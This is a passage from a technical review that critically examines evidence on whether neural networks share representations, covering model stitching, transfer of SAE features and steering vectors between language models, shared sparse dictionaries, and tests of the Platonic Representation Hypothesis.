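Athanasiadis and colleagues found that stricter objectives don't fully solve the problem. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with a few added pixels whose colour indicated the class. It learned to rely on these pixels and did barely better than chance on ordinary images. They stitched it into a receiver trained on ordinary images, and fitted T on images with the pixels added. In the deep layers, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver under all the objectives, including activation matching. Deep layers mostly represent the class, so they can be matched even though the sender gets the class from the added pixels and the receiver gets it from the rest of the picture.

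To fix this, they create an image x′ for each training image x by starting from random noise and adjusting it over 200 steps until the sender's activation is almost the same as for x. They then train T on the x′ images, with the receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

To see why this helps, suppose that f_early(x′) = f_early(x) exactly, and that T fits the receiver's activations on x′ perfectly. T gives the same result for x as for x′, so its error on x is

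‖g_early(x′) − g_early(x)‖.

This measures how differently the receiver responds to two inputs that produce the same response in the sender. For the pixel-trained sender, x′ must contain the right pixels but can otherwise be noise. The receiver responds only to the noise, so its response to x′ contains little information about the class, and T can't learn anything useful from it.

The method cannot help when T is trained on labels, because x′ keeps the label of x. T then receives the same activation and target for x′ as for x, and training never uses the receiver's response to x′.

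Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same receiver: the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network trained mostly without labels, and the pixel-trained network. Under the new method, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the pixel-trained network it quickly dropped to chance. They also tested whether T would use pixel cues that were absent from both networks' training. With ordinary stitching, T used them under every objective. The new method greatly reduced this use, often to almost nothing, although some remained in vision transformers when T was trained on outputs.

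They then returned to Balogh and Jelasity's earlier finding that robust networks, which train partly on images altered to fool them, are functionally similar to ordinary ones. Standard stitching again made the two kinds look compatible on normal images, but the new method revealed clear differences. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairing, including ordinary networks trained from different seeds.

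That last comparison makes the test harder to interpret. The x′ images start as noise and may look like nothing in the training data. Ordinary networks are known to differ in how they respond to such images, so two of them could share nearly all their features on real photographs and still score poorly. The test is probably best at exposing a false match. A low score is less informative when the two networks are otherwise similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists for checking any of these methods. In one of their sanity checks, they stitched a large vision transformer to itself, and output training with x′ images failed to recover the identity map.

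### Testing both directions, and swapping one variable

Like a linear fit, a stitch can work in one direction and fail in the other, because no map can restore information that the sender has discarded. To measure how common this is, Almudévar and Ortega trained stitches in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers, drawn from 58 image models with 14 architectures. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often near zero, but for many pairs it was large. They also proved that training T on labels minimises the information about the labels that the receiver's layer provides and the sender's does not, counting only what the permitted maps and the receiver's later layers can use. They often found high stitching scores where the activations themselves fitted poorly, since two networks can both have enough of this information while differing in everything else.

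For the same reason, success in both directions is necessary but not sufficient. Smith and colleagues' shape and colour-patch networks pass in both directions. The stitch from colour to shape succeeded, and the reverse stitch raised accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%.

*Model Alignment Search*, which Grant introduced in 2025, causally tests whether two networks share a specific variable, such as the number of items counted so far. It learns an invertible linear map for each network, chosen so that a few of the new coordinates hold that variable. It then copies only those coordinates from one network into the other, leaving the rest of the receiver's activation unchanged, and checks whether the receiver behaves as though its count had changed accordingly. This test is harder to pass by copying a finished answer, because the receiver must combine the copied count with whatever it processes next.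 Restricting the maps to linear ones matters here too, because Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match almost anything.

### Compatibility by design

All these methods look for compatibility between networks that were not trained to be compatible. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) proposes specifying compatibility in advance. A protocol states where in the computation networks exchange information, what the exchanged vector (called a packet) must mean, and what the receiving network must be able to do with it. Developers train their networks to meet the specification, so packets can pass between them without a fitted T.

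Bagheri's main control compares two groups of four small networks. Each network learned to look up the value paired with a key and passed its intermediate result through a packet of four numbers. One group trained only on the task. The other also learned to make its packets readable under a shared four-class code. All eight networks were 100% accurate on the task. When networks in the same group exchanged packets, accuracy was 100% with the shared code and 35.65% without it. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 28 to 100 percentage points, because there were few networks.

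Networks that succeed at the same task can't necessarily exchange activations directly. This isn't evidence against a shared feature space, since two networks that differ only by a rotation would also fail without a map. In a related experiment, Bagheri fitted maps between networks after training, and these worked about as well as the protocol. A separate nonlinear map for each pair scored 0.966 and the protocol scored 0.968, where 1 is roughly full recovery of the receiver's normal performance. The advantage of a protocol is that a later network can join without access to the earlier ones.

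Agreement also did not spread beyond what the protocol specified. In one experiment, the networks had to keep track of four variables, each with four possible values, and the protocol fixed the code for three of them. Those three transferred with 95% accuracy, but the fourth transferred with 26% accuracy, about chance. Every network nevertheless encoded the fourth variable almost perfectly internally.

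Another of Bagheri's experiments avoids the weakness that Smith and colleagues exposed in stitched classifiers, where the sender may already have computed the answer. The sender receives a number s and a shift r₁, and must send a packet conveying m = (s + r₁) mod 4. The receiver then gets a second shift, r₂, and must output (m + r₂) mod 4. Since the sender never receives r₂, sending its own final answer would give at most 25% accuracy. Across 2,450 ordered pairs of networks, packets from another network recovered 84% of the gap between the receiver's performance on corrupted and on intact inputs, compared with 5% for corrupted packets. The same design would suit a fitted T between networks trained without a protocol, because T could not succeed merely by matching clusters of final answers.

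## Moving features and steering directions between language models

Stitching moves a whole activation from one network to another. Interpretability researchers would also like to move single features and steering vectors between language models. They usually look for the features with SAEs, which makes it harder to compare features across models because the dictionary an SAE learns depends on its own training as well as on the model.

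### Dictionaries from separately trained SAEs

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from pairs of language models that share a tokenizer. They ran both models on the same text and paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity correlated best with its own. They then dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of pairs usually remained. They stacked the decoder directions of the remaining features into two matrices, with one row per feature where most comparisons have one row per input.

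For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the average canonical correlation between the matrices' leading directions was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired features at random. This is a real correspondence, because they paired features using only when they fire and computed the score using only their directions. Groups of related features often matched too. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

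Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of the directions compared, so they cannot establish the similarity up to rotation that Lan and colleagues describe. They also measured the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances between features. For the same Gemma layers, this was 0.195, well above the 0.0004 for random pairing but much lower than the canonical correlation score of 0.70. The evidence for a linear relation between the matched features is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rotation.

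Most features have no match, and these are harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that separately trained SAEs disagree on most features even across seeds. One SAE might have a single direction for dogs where another has a direction for each breed. A feature missing from a model's dictionary may therefore still be present in the model. To know how much agreement to expect between two models, we would first need to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree.

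### One rotation between copies of Pythia-70m

McCann avoided this problem by applying a single SAE to several networks. The main test used the nine copies of Pythia-70m, whose residual streams have 512 dimensions. McCann trained an SAE on the first copy, using 256 passages of 256 tokens each, and applied it to the other eight at seven depths, then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each copy and depth and applied the SAE again. The table gives the range of averages across depths.

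| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of the reconstruction | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activity between copies | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The first row shows the paper's main result. According to the abstract, the recovered scores are within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own copy, but the detailed discussion gives that margin only for the toy transformers.

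An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the features do not match. McCann also gave the toy model's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations of other toy networks scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990, although the noise contains no features. The score seems to depend mostly on whether the rotation has aligned the means and covariances, which a wrong rotation could also do. For example, reversing a principal direction leaves the covariance unchanged but reverses every feature's component along that direction.

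A negative score without rotation is weak evidence that two networks differ, because two checkpoints of the same network can also produce one. McCann got −0.86 when comparing an early checkpoint of one Pythia copy with its final checkpoint, and applying a rotation raised the score to 0.73.

The correlations in the second row are a better test because they compare each feature's activity on each token. They rise from almost nothing, so the rotation carries some features across. But even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19% of the variance in a feature's activity. McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between copies and leaves a small residual, but these figures suggest the residual is large. Some of it may come from the SAE, since a small error in an activation can switch a sparse feature on or off.

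### Why a random-looking rotation is weak evidence

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from rotations drawn uniformly at random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for random rotations in 512 dimensions. Their eigenvalues also had the distribution expected of random rotations, with a p-value of about 1.000.

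However, Procrustes also returns a uniformly random rotation when there is no correspondence. Suppose Y is Gaussian noise unrelated to X, and Q is the fitted rotation. Rotating the noise by a fixed matrix O leaves its distribution unchanged but changes the fitted rotation to QO, so every rotation is equally likely. Two networks that match perfectly can also give a uniformly random rotation, because rotationally symmetric initial weights favour no orientation. We therefore can't use the rotation's spectrum to distinguish a perfect match from no match.

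Matrices other than random rotations can also produce these two statistics. The squared distance between Q and the identity is 2d − 2 tr(Q), where tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries, so any Q whose diagonal sums to roughly zero is about 32 away. For example, the matrix that moves each neuron's value to the next neuron and the last value to the first is exactly 32 from the identity. Its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, so it would pass the eigenvalue test as well. McCann separately checked that the fitted rotations are not close to permutations, which the eigenvalues alone could not have shown. The high p-value is also unsurprising, because the test assumes independent values, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation repel each other and so are more evenly spaced than independent values would be.

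### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann then trained a separate SAE on each copy and compared the dictionaries without any rotation. At intermediate depths, at least 99% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best partner's similarity averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. A decoder rebuilds activations by adding up its directions, so a rotation that turns one copy's activations into another's should turn the decoder's directions too. In 512 dimensions, a direction and its randomly rotated image typically have a cosine of about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04. Even the best match from a dictionary of 4,096 random directions, or eight features per dimension, would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

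The directions may match so closely because the SAEs started from the same random dictionary and training on so little text barely changed it. They would then match whatever the networks had learned. This is only a conjecture, because the paper does not specify the SAEs' initial weights. If it is right, retraining one SAE from a different seed should lower the cosines to around 0.16. McCann repeats the high cosines in a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), and asks readers to scrutinise the claim about uniform randomness, but the cosines deserve at least as much scrutiny. The improvement in feature correlations does not depend on the cosines, because it comes from a single SAE.

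The claim about steering has less support. According to the abstract, the rotation also transfers steering vectors, but in the experiments McCann applied the vectors without rotating them. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output probabilities of other Pythia copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original copy. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which is never negative. It can show that the vectors had a larger effect on the other copies, but not that the effect was reversed. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that steering will work better after rotation.

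### Carrying steering vectors through an affine map

Bello and colleagues tested steering vectors translated from one model to another with an affine map. They assume that each text corresponds to a point in a universal feature space, and that each model's activation is a linear projection of that point plus an offset. From this they infer that an affine map relates the activations of any two models.

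This inference also requires that whatever the target model keeps be linearly recoverable from the source model, because otherwise no exact affine map from source to target exists. Suppose the universal space has three independent coordinates, the source keeps the first two, and the target keeps the last two. The source then contains no information about the third coordinate, so no map can recover it.

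Bello and colleagues' direct evidence for a universal space also looks weak. They fitted a linear map from the decoder matrix of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B to that of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 16,384 features. The error was about 114, which they consider small. If each feature's direction has length 1, as is common, predicting zero for everything would give an error of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 input columns would capture 3,584/16,384 ≈ 22% of the squared length by chance, which leaves an error of √12,800 ≈ 113. So if the directions do have length 1, the fit was no better than chance. This would not be surprising, because the fit pairs features by their position in each list, and separately trained SAEs list their features in unrelated orders. Bello and colleagues report that random matrices gave much larger errors, but those matrices may simply have had larger entries.

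The steering results are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps between the two Gemma models on general text and chat data. They computed a steering vector for refusals from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts and mapped it to the other model. GPT-4.1 rated 15 responses at each steering strength. In both directions, the mapped vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector. On most multiple-choice tests of other behaviours, mapped vectors shifted the larger model's answers in similar ways to its own vectors.

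The published formula for mapping a steering vector includes the affine map's offset. A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so the offset should cancel. Adding it shifts every mapped vector by the same amount in a direction unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

Steering tests only a few directions, so a map could pass these tests and still distort most of the space. The result may also depend on the models. Bello et al. note that concurrent work by Oozeer et al. reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map.

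### Combining several layers

Fitting an affine map between two layers requires choosing which layers to compare. Many researchers pair layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATCHA, a method that learns the correspondence instead. MATCHA predicts each target layer from a weighted average of all the source layers. It computes the weights separately for each prompt, then applies the same feature map, a matrix followed by a small nonlinear network, to every layer.

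MATCHA was trained on 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven language models, using the final token of each prompt. The table shows how often the predicted activation was closer to the correct prompt's activation than to any other prompt's.

| Method | Similar sizes | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Same feature map, layers paired by relative depth | 73% | 76% | 69% |
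| Separate linear regression for each pair of layers | 54% | 62% | 63% |

The second row isolates the benefit of learning which layers correspond. The learned weights roughly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the researchers kept only the largest weight for each target layer, retrieval got worse. That comparison is less fair than the one in the table because it removes layers that the trained feature map relies on.

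A band of layers doesn't necessarily mean that the source model spreads one layer's computation over several. In a residual stream, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the data may barely determine how to divide the weight between them. Averaging over neighbouring layers may also reduce noise.

The last row is weak evidence that linear maps are inadequate. The training set had 1,030 conversations, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of these models. If each regression used only the final tokens of those conversations, it had too little data to determine a full matrix. MATCHA shares its feature map across layers, so it gets many examples from each conversation. Because MATCHA's feature map is nonlinear and its layer weights depend on the prompt, its success does not show that a linear map is enough either.

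MATCHA also transferred probes and steering vectors better than the alternatives. A probe trained on the target model to detect incorrect answers scored 0.66 to 0.69 on translated source activations, where 0.5 is chance. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 0.65 to 0.66. Steering involved translating the source activation into the target's space, applying the target's refusal vector, and translating the resulting change back. Steering worked much better with MATCHA than with the other maps on all three test sets.

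### A shared interface for models that pass a screen

MATCHA needs a new map for every pair of models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect every model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear map into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small nonlinear networks. The maps are trained to reconstruct each model's activations, predict the other models' activations, and place activations from the same text close together.

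Before training, Kim and colleagues screened nine candidate models. They fitted ridge maps between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B, then tested whether a translated activation could identify the right text among 4,096. They kept only the models for which this worked more than half the time.

| Candidate | Correct text found | Explained variance, from Llama | Explained variance, to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
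| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | 0.30 | −1.33 |

Even for the models that passed, the linear maps left more than half the variance unexplained. Retrieval can still be almost perfect when two models differ this much, because it only requires the right text to be closer to the prediction than the wrong ones are. A prediction that explains 40% of the variance has a cosine of roughly √0.4 ≈ 0.63 with the correct activation. If the activations varied equally in just 100 independent directions, the closest of the 4,095 wrong texts would typically have a cosine of about 0.37.

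The rejected models matter just as much for the question of universality. More than half the candidates failed, so the later results describe only models chosen because a linear map already worked between them. Using Qwen3 instead of Llama as the reference gave the same split between accepted and rejected models.

The gap between 5% and 98% is nevertheless suspiciously wide for a gradual difference in what models learn. Llama predicted Apertus almost as well as it predicted OLMo, but the map from Apertus to Llama did far worse than guessing the mean. The cause could be an unstable fit, perhaps due to a few extreme activations, rather than missing information. Mismatched text positions are also possible, since Kim and colleagues report how well token boundaries line up only for the models they used.

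They also tested whether a receiving model could compute with a translated activation by replacing its last-token activation, halfway through the network, with one translated from another model. The receiver's next-token prediction then matched its normal prediction 72% to 88% of the time. The two original models agreed only 59% to 67% of the time, so the receiver's later layers largely determined the result. For every receiver except OLMo, the prediction loss rose by at most 0.07 nats.

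This is encouraging, but the receiver kept its own activations for all earlier tokens and could still attend to them. Inserting a translated activation from a different text would show how much of the result depended on the translation.

### A close fit that the receiver could not use

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) replaced activations for the whole prompt. They scaled Pythia-410M's activations to length 1, then fitted a linear map to them from Pythia-160M's activations. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own and explained 88% of their variance. They then inserted the translated activations two thirds of the way through Pythia-410M while it answered questions that required combining several facts.

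| Change to the receiver | Answers containing the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Text written by the sender, in place of the source passage | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added at very low strength | 9.3% |
| Blend with 30% translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations as replacements, rescaled | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from another question | 0.5% |

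The small gain from adding translated activations was within the margin of error. The test was unlikely to show a benefit because both models received the same prompt and the smaller one had no extra information. Even the sender's text didn't help. The additive strength of 0.01 may also have been too low to have much effect.

The failure of replacement is more informative. Reinserting the receiver's own activations did no harm, so the procedure itself worked. Rescaling the translated activations to the right length barely helped, and they still did almost as badly as activations from a different question.

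A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error of about 24% of the activation's length, and like other pooled scores it can be high despite large errors in the smaller components. Kim and colleagues obtained usable activations from models whose initial linear maps explained only about 40% of the variance. The percentages are not comparable, because they first gave every coordinate equal variance and later trained a more flexible map. They also replaced a single token and scored a single prediction, which is much easier than replacing a whole prompt and generating an answer.

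### Training one dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a single SAE for several models from the start. A crosscoder learns one sparse dictionary for several sets of activations, and researchers often use it to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In a universal SAE, a randomly chosen model encodes each batch and every model decodes it. Ognev and colleagues developed a third version, SharedSAE, and trained it on Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 base models with about a billion parameters each.

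The four models have different tokenizers, so Ognev and colleagues divide each text into the shortest pieces that end at a token boundary in every model, and take each model's activation at the end of each piece. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number, such as 100, is meant to represent the same property in all four.

SharedSAE selects features jointly so that the models use the same ones. It scales each model's list of coefficients to length 1, adds the lists together, and keeps the features with the largest totals. Suppose two models have the coefficients (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4) for three features, and we can keep two. Adding the raw numbers gives (30, 43, 4), so we would keep the first two features, mainly because the first model's coefficients are larger. After scaling, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), their sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), and we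 keep the last two. Each model keeps its original, unscaled coefficients for the chosen features.

Half the time during training, the selection uses a single randomly chosen model, so that the SAE also works when only one model is available. The loss also has a cross-reconstruction term, which trains each decoder to rebuild its own model's activation from every other model's coefficients, after adjusting for their overall size.

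| Method | Explained variance with one model selecting | Explained variance from another model's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC, an earlier shared SAE | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the explained variance of separate SAEs. Explained variance fell most for Gemma-3, from 0.868 to 0.821. When SharedSAE's reconstructions replaced a model's activations, they also preserved next-token predictions nearly as well as reconstructions from separate SAEs did.

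Ognev and colleagues report that SharedSAE predicts one model's activations from another's better than the best affine map for all 12 ordered pairs. But the average of 0.749 in the table comes from joint selection, which uses the target model as well as the source to select the active features, and the size adjustment also uses the target's coefficients. An affine map gets no information from the target, so a fair comparison has to select features using the source model alone.

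The Gemma-3 results are relevant to the screen by Kim and colleagues, which rejected a larger model from the same family. With joint selection, coefficients from the other three models explained 78% to 79% of Gemma-3's variance. Using the target in selection inflates these figures, and the two Gemma-3 models differ in size, but Gemma-3 models seem unlikely to have features unrelated to those of other models.

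### What a jointly trained space can show

When SharedSAE is trained, joint selection makes the models use the same features, and cross-reconstruction penalises features that mean different things in different models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may partly reflect these training constraints, and they claim only that one dictionary can be learned for these models.

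In a comparison of SharedSAE and SPARC, SPARC's features correlated better across models when all the models selected features together, but SharedSAE's correlated better when each model selected its own. Part of SPARC's apparent agreement therefore came from imposing the same selection on every model. Under separate selection, SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separately trained SAEs whose features were matched after training.

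That advantage doesn't mean that joint training created the common features. Separate SAEs can divide the same activations into features in many ways, and joint training imposes one division on all the models. Training also can't make unrelated activations predict each other on new text, so the held-out scores depend on something the models already had in common. If the models had needed very different features, we would expect a shared dictionary to lose more than 3.4% of the explained variance, unless it was large enough to hold a separate set for each model. But all four models used most features about equally often. Some of what the models share may only reflect the words in the text, which also affect the activations of untrained networks. Training the same dictionary on untrained networks would show how much.

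SharedSAE also does not constrain the geometry of features. Each model has its own decoder, and the loss does not require the angle between two features to be the same in every model. A successful shared dictionary is therefore evidence that models respond to similar properties of text, but not that a rotation relates their activations.

Freezing the shared space before adding another model is a stricter test, because the new model cannot change the space. Kim and colleagues did this with OLMo, fitting only its linear maps into and out of the shared space. Probes for nine behaviours, trained on the other four models, scored an average of 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on those four. With a shared SAE trained without OLMo, about 24 of the 32 features selected for each text were the same for OLMo as for any of the other models.

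OLMo's maps were still fitted to bring its activations close to the other models' average on the same texts, and OLMo had already passed the screen. Its success shows that a linear map can bring a model's activations into a space built without that model, and that probes and SAE features still work there. Mapping the five rejected models into the same frozen space would be a harder test.

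## Whether representations converge as models improve

More than half of the language models that Kim and colleagues screened could not be matched by a linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) predicts that such differences will shrink as models improve. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on images, text or other data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. In its idealised form, the hypothesis predicts that a rotation, which is a linear operator, relates the representations of any two sufficiently capable networks.

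### Why an ideal image model and an ideal language model would match

The argument assumes a simplified world made of discrete events. Each way of observing the world, such as photographing or describing it, gives every event exactly one observation, and no two events share one. A contrastive learner then learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. For an ideal learner f and observations a and b,

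f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Contexture theory uses the same ratio without the logarithm.

Suppose thunder and rain each make up 10% of events, and 3% of nearby pairs consist of thunder and then rain. The ratio is 0.03/0.01 = 3. It is the same for photographs as for descriptions, because switching between them only relabels the events. The image learner and the language learner therefore have the same dot products up to a constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, since

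‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b).

If two sets of points have the same pairwise distances, they differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection, so an orthogonal map relates the two learners' activations once we centre them.

Real observations are not one-to-one. A photograph has many correct captions, and Huh and colleagues concede that an image can hardly convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that missing information limits how closely two representations can align, but leave open whether the limit matters in practice. They also give more general reasons to expect convergence, including that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation.

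### Mutual nearest neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues count shared neighbours. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs whose activations lie closest to its own in the first network, and let N_Y(i) be the same for the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

m = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

For example, suppose two networks each represent five inputs by a single number.

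| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Second network | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

With k = 1, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 1. The score is lower with k = 2.

| Input | Two nearest in the first network | Two nearest in the second | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, E | 1/2 |
| B | A, C | A, E | 1/2 |
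| C | D, B | D, E | 1/2 |
| D | C, E | C, E | 1 |
| E | D, C | D, B | 1/2 |

The average is 0.6. For unrelated networks, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. The choice of k therefore affects both the score and its chance level.

Even the perfect score at k = 1 does not mean that the map between the networks is simple. The second network leaves A and B in place but reverses the order of C, D and E, and the best linear fit explains only 48% of the variance.

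Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, using k = 10 nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more of 19 benchmark tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Many of the models were trained on synthetic images, so differences in training data may explain part of this pattern.

Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest alignment score over all pairs of layers. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

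They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they adopted the neighbour score after a stricter measure had given a weaker result.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) challenged the evidence for convergence. It showed that larger models can score higher on common similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated.

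One cause is width, because CKA's chance level can rise with it. For independent random activations with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for 256 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance levels are lower but can still rise with width. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width.

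The other cause is the search over layers. If the chance scores of 100 layer pairs vary independently around the same mean, the highest will on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations above that mean. With 400 pairs, it will lie about 3 standard deviations above. Deeper models have more pairs to search, so chance alone raises their best score. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

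To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times and recompute the score. They sort the true score together with the shuffled ones and take the value τ at the 95th percentile. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st smallest of 201 scores. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Scores at or below τ become 0, and a perfect score stays 1. For example, with τ = 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the maximum again, so that τ accounts for the increase in score from picking the best layer.

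They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of a score based on orthogonal Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart they are.

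Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. The remaining correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are much weaker than the originals, but they do not rule out global convergence.

### Larger evaluation sets

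In a set of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only two cars, an image model and a language model will probably both pair them. With millions of images, the image model may instead pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the original 1,024 queries and searching for their neighbours in much larger sets.

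The score between DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model, fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Models that take the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with each other on the larger sets, so large sets alone do not drive every score to zero.

The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance is not evidence of convergence to one representation. When they kept k at 1% of the set's size as the set grew, the score stayed stable. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured fairly coarse agreement.

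The trend of better models aligning more closely was also less general than it had seemed. With a million pairs, better language models no longer had higher alignment scores at k = 10, although the trend returned when k was 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' own mean did. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction.

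Another experiment matched each image with several captions, or each caption with several images. The neighbour score fell, but Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to the measure, which cannot distinguish misalignment from unequal numbers of examples on the two sides.

They then asked what image and language models do share, using ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between the two kinds of model was 83% to 92% of the agreement between image models. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the rank correlation between two networks' lists of distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so short captions cannot explain the whole gap.

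Most of the agreement between image and language models lay in a few directions. RSA between them was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three leading directions of each representation, but fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed about the same. This fits the earlier evidence from image classifiers that separately trained networks share a small minority of their components.

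Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Their class-by-class figures support this less clearly, because fine structure matched about as well as coarse structure when each was compared with agreement between image models. Agreement on the average positions of the classes was 0.79, about 84% of the lowest score between image models. Agreement on the ordering of photographs within a class was 77% to 85% of the corresponding level.

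### Separating relations from distances

Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement mixes two differences, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances and versions of both measures that require distances to agree.

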